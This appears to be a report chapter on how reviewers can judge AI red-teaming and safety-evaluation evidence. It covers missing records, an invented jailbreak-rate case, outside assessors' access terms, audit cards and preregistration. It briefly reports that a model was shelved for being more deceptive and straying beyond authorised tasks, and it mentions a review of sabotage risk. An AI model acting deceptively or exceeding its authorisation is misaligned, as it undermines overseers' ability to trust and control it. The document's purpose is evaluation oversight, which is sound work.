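A faulty test can give the same wrong result every time. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong reference answers, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. An agent that did one of the faulty tasks correctly could still be marked as failing in every run. Repeating the test would reproduce the score and make it look more trustworthy without correcting it.

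The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes construct validity, which means that a test measures what its makers say it measures, from external validity, which means that the results hold under real conditions. It points out that the EU's Code of Practice requires external and internal validity as well as reproducibility. A company therefore can't satisfy the Code just by showing that someone else got the same score.

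Kaur gives a reason to doubt external validity. On a measure of shared vocabulary, harmful requests in two public test sets had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other, but only 0.057 to a sample of 9,089 real messages to chatbots. A second measure gave almost the same result. Most of those messages came from ordinary users, so the test prompts could still resemble the ones that attackers send, but nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check.

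New prompts written from the same instructions can't reveal a fault in those instructions. Suppose the instructions for the invented test asked for prompts in English only. Other writers could follow them exactly and get 2.0% again, even if the same requests succeeded 10% of the time in Swahili. The reviewer would have to change the instructions to find that out.

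## Reaching a decision when records are missing

Release reviewers rarely receive every record they ask for, and they usually have to decide by a fixed date. Suppose the developer's package in the invented case, which covers 500 prompts and 10 successes (2.0%), has only two gaps. The labelling guide has no date, so the developer may have written it after reading the answers. The package also lacks an overlap report, so the reviewer doesn't know how many prompts resemble the safety-training data.

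### Four possible outcomes

The reviewer should first write out in full the claim that the release depends on, such as "When an attacker sends the released system a new harmful prompt once, it gives meaningful help about 2.0% of the time." The shorter claim "The attack success rate is 2.0%" is too vague to test. Each missing record leaves a particular part of the full claim unsupported.

For each gap, the reviewer can then work through these steps:

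1. Look for a substitute. An old email with the labelling guide attached would date it well enough.
2. Estimate how far the gap could move the score. If the decision would be the same anywhere in that range, accept the claim and note the gap.
3. Otherwise, cut the part of the claim that depends on the missing record. If what remains is enough for the decision, narrow the claim to that.
4. If the decision needs the missing part and the developer can still produce the record, accept the claim on a dated condition.
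5. If the developer can't produce the record, or waiting for it would expose people to serious harm, refuse to count the score.

A reviewer who refuses to count a score proceeds as if nobody had measured the rate. This doesn't mean the system is unsafe, but the case for release has to rest on other evidence. Any confirmed successes still count, because otherwise a developer could get rid of bad results by losing the records.

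| Missing record | Part of the claim it removes | What the reviewer can still say | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the tested system | "The released system" | Some version failed on 10 prompts | Refuse to count, unless the developer can test the release version |
| Run record | "Once" | Ten prompts succeeded after an unknown number of attempts | Narrow |
| Dataset record, with provenance | The kind of attack the rate covers | The rate holds for these 500 prompts | Narrow |
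| Labelling guidance | "Meaningful help" | A judge flagged 10 answers | Dated condition: relabel the saved answers under a written rule |
| Judge record | "About 2.0%" | A judge with unknown error rates reported 2.0% | Dated condition: hand-label a sample |
| Item-level results | The total, and any prompt-by-prompt comparison | The developer reports 10 successes | Refuse to count |
| Redaction log | The link between the shared prompts and the published rate | The reviewer's own result on the shared prompts | Narrow |
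| Split record and contamination check | "New" | The rate on prompts the system may have met in training | Narrow, or a dated condition if the training data still exists |
| Retention rule | Any later check | The reviewer can check the score today | Dated condition: a written rule before release |

### The undated guide and the missing overlap report

Suppose the developer and the reviewer agreed before the test that the upper end of the score's 95% interval must be below 5%. For 10 successes in 500, the upper end is 3.6%.

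The reviewer can't find a dated copy of the guide but still has the full set of answers. One clause in the guide, which counts harmful instructions as a failed attack if they leave out a necessary quantity, looks like a late addition. Relabelling the answers without that clause gives 14 successful attacks (2.8%) and raises the upper end of the interval to 4.6%. This is still below the limit, so the missing date wouldn't change the decision if it were the only gap.

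In the worst case for the overlap, the system refused every familiar prompt. All the successful attacks would then have come from the smaller number of unseen prompts, so the success rate for new attacks would be higher than the overall rate.

| Reading of the guide | Successes | Upper end with no overlap | Familiar prompts that would push it past 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 10 | 3.6% | About 140 |
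| Without the suspicious clause | 14 | 4.6% | About 36 |

If the guide is trustworthy, the missing report matters only when more than a quarter of the prompts were familiar, but if the guide is in doubt, about 7% is enough for it to matter. A reviewer who assessed the two gaps separately could have accepted both, so it is important to test the worst case for all the gaps together.

The developer still has the training data and could run the comparison in a few days, so a condition with a deadline makes sense. It might require the head of safety training to deliver an overlap report by 26 October 2026, six days before the planned release. The upper end for the unmatched prompts, counted without the suspicious clause, would have to be below 5%. If the report is late or the result is too high, the developer delays the release. The developer has less reason to meet a deadline that falls after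 release, so that kind of deadline needs an automatic consequence, such as a limit on who can use the system.

In the meantime, the reviewer can accept the narrower claim that 10 of these 500 prompts succeeded under the guide as supplied. If the card also reported that the rate had fallen since the previous release, the reviewer should not count that comparison, because the developer may have scored the two releases under different rules.

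### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

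Outsiders could see that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. They couldn't tell from these reports how badly GPT-6.1 had done or how demanding the standard was. This missing information matters less for a decision to delay than for a decision to release, because a company has little to gain from inventing a failure that blocks its own launch, and it can reverse an unnecessary delay.

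A reviewer can't safely infer that GPT-6.2 passed the tests that GPT-6.1 failed without both models' item-level results under the same judge and cutoff, and the number of candidate versions that OpenAI tested in between.

### Outside assessors and their terms

Developers can let outsiders read records they won't publish, but the value of this depends on what the outsiders may say afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. According to *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody should regard that work as an audit.

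METR now has much stronger rights. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment, workspace and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto publication.

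Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

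The same access let METR compare the public and private versions of a company document, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The confidential version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

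OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research and Transluce have published their terms in some detail, and these appear below beside METR's terms at Anthropic.

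| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Redaction | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
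| Other limits on publication | None stated in METR's November reports | Information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions or a refusal to confirm affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and the effect on the conclusions |

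The details for Apollo Research come from its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

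OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them. A delay is reasonable when the findings include a working attack. But if the delay runs past the release date and reviewers can't see the findings confidentially, they have to decide as if the assessment didn't exist.

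Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the scopes are narrow, only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo Research was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and that the limits may prevent a definite finding.

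In the invented case, an assessor with access to the safety-training data could produce the missing overlap report without publishing any of the data. The assessor would run the comparison on the developer's computers and report the number of matches and successes. If the developer redacted those numbers, the assessor could say so, but a reviewer who couldn't see them would still have no overlap report. The reviewer could rely on the assessor's overall conclusion instead, but would then have to trust the assessor's judgment as well as its honesty.

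Nobody can count on getting even this much. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may not cover the score either.

### What assessors should disclose about themselves

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that assessors publish the context of their work along with the results. An audit card covers six features:

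- the assessors' expertise and background
- what they assessed and for what purpose
- how they did it and how to read the scores
- their access to the system, with their time, money and computing power
- how they were chosen and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors

Across all six, assessors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

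The team scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, giving each component 0, 1 or 2 points. The reports did fairly well at describing what the assessors had tested, averaging 1.25. Information about access averaged 0.35, and only seven reports gave any. Information about how assessors were selected and paid averaged 0.15. All seven reports from Apollo Research, METR and the UK institute scored zero on that component, which is a concern because outsiders' reports are valuable mainly for their independence. The scores measure disclosure, so a zero doesn't mean that anyone had a conflict of interest.

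Some assessors now disclose more about their funding and conflicts of interest. Transluce announced before starting its work that it would take no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. METR, a nonprofit, says on its "About" page that donations fund it and that AI companies have given it access and tokens. It also promises to disclose any conflicts of interest that it can't remove.

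An audit card for the invented case might state that the developer chose two reviewers and paid them a fixed fee, that they relabelled all 500 answers but had no access to the training data, and that neither was a chemist. A reader would then know not to rely on the reviewers' verdicts about chemical weapons, even if they had worked carefully.

### Registering the plan before the test

The undated guide would have caused no trouble if the developer had given someone else a copy before the test. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) describes a protocol based on this idea. Evaluators set their goals, design the test and write a project plan, then register the plan before running anything. They may change it later, but they must document and justify each change.

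Registration limits selective reporting by committing the developer to one way of calculating a score. Without it, the invented developer could use two judges, two cutoffs and two ways of treating disputed answers to calculate eight scores from the same 500 answers, then publish the lowest. Carro and colleagues complain that developers say very little in recent system cards about why they chose particular tests or whether they ran others. A reviewer with the list of registered plans can check for tests missing from the card and ask for their results.

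The protocol borrows from medicine and psychology, where Carro and colleagues say registration tends to reduce false positives. Their six example projects show that people can use the protocol, but not that it makes AI test results more accurate. A developer could also run the test privately, see the score and then register a plan that fits it, so the reviewer should compare the registration date with the run record and the access logs.

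Exploratory red-teaming is harder to plan because testers need to follow unexpected leads. They can still register the time available, the methods they will start with and the rule for stopping. Anything they find outside the plan shouldn't count toward the published rate.

### Cost, speed, attackers and box-ticking

NIST's documentation draft, whose dataset template could serve as a starting point for a package, lists four trade-offs. More informative documents are harder to keep clear and manageable, harder to keep up to date, and more likely to include material unsuitable for the public. Documenting continuously also makes the workload harder to manage. A longer package therefore isn't always better. A 60-page record that still describes last month's filter may mislead a reviewer more than a current two-page one.

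Amironesei and Dunietz accept that the time and money needed for documentation grow roughly in proportion to its extent, but note that it can save work later. For the invented test, the developer might need 10 hours for the labelling guide, 17 to have a person read every answer, 10 for the overlap check and 20 for the remaining records. That is 57 hours, or about a week and a half of one person's time, and the test software can log most of the run automatically. Keeping a frozen system and hiring vetted specialists would cost much more. Cost is therefore a weak objection to keeping logs and guidance, but a serious one to requiring a developer to store a large model securely for years.

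Documentation can also slow a release, or speed it up if staff can find information easily. Most of the avoidable delay comes from reconstructing records at the end. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend writing partial internal records at each milestone, to combine later. The four outcomes also help, because only a gap that could change the decision needs to hold up the release. But some delay is intended, because a review can't prevent a bad release unless it finishes before launch.

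Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a check of the final model comes too late for some risks, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. That is a good reason to start keeping records during training.

The worry about attackers is justified for working attacks, and different readers can receive different versions of the package. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the developer learns of security vulnerabilities before the public does. These include the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as a jailbreak that works on almost any request. Most flaws in a model's behaviour fall into a separate category. Even with these precautions, a complete package gathers the most dangerous prompts in one place, and every extra copy could be stolen. Reviewers should read those files on the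 developer's premises where they can.

Some developers may also use confidentiality to hide embarrassing results. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it had the unredacted original and assessed the redactions as well as the report. Its criteria included the scope of the redactions and whether METR agreed with the published reasons for them. A release review could ask an outside assessor to do the same for a redaction log.

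Box-ticking is the hardest objection to answer, because more forms can make it worse. Carro and colleagues warn that a factsheet completed after a test can "wash" poor practices and give "a false sense of quality". Amironesei and Dunietz note that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions, but they may also just write more carefully. A reviewer can check a few entries against the original files and treat any record that fails as missing. A developer with nine polished documents, one of them a false overlap report, would then be no better off than one that had admitted the gap, and might be worse off, since the reviewer would have reason to doubt the other eight.

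### A smaller package

Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to fit documentation to their size and capacity. Suppose five people build a restaurant-booking assistant on another company's hosted model and test it with 100 hostile prompts. They could put this package together in a few days.

| Record | Smaller version |
|---|---|
| Tested system | The provider's exact model name, the test date, the full instructions, and any tools and filters |
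| Run record and item-level results | A spreadsheet with a row for each attempt and the settings at the top |
| Dataset record | The source of each group of prompts |
| Labelling guidance and judge record | A dated half-page with three borderline examples; two people label every answer |
| Split record | "Unknown" for the provider's training data; a list of prompts the team used while adjusting its instructions |
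| Sensitive fields and retention | No real people in the prompts; one named owner and a deletion date |

If the 100 prompts are independent and none makes the assistant fail, the team has good evidence that the failure rate is below 3% for prompts of that kind. That may be enough when the worst likely outcome is a rude message or a false booking. If the assistant can also charge customers' cards, the team needs a separate, stricter test of payments.

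The size of the evidence package should depend on the harm the system could do, even for a small team. A team of five that releases a model that could help someone make a biological weapon needs full records for that risk. If the team can't produce them, it can either pay an outside laboratory to run the test or restrict the release to users it has vetted.
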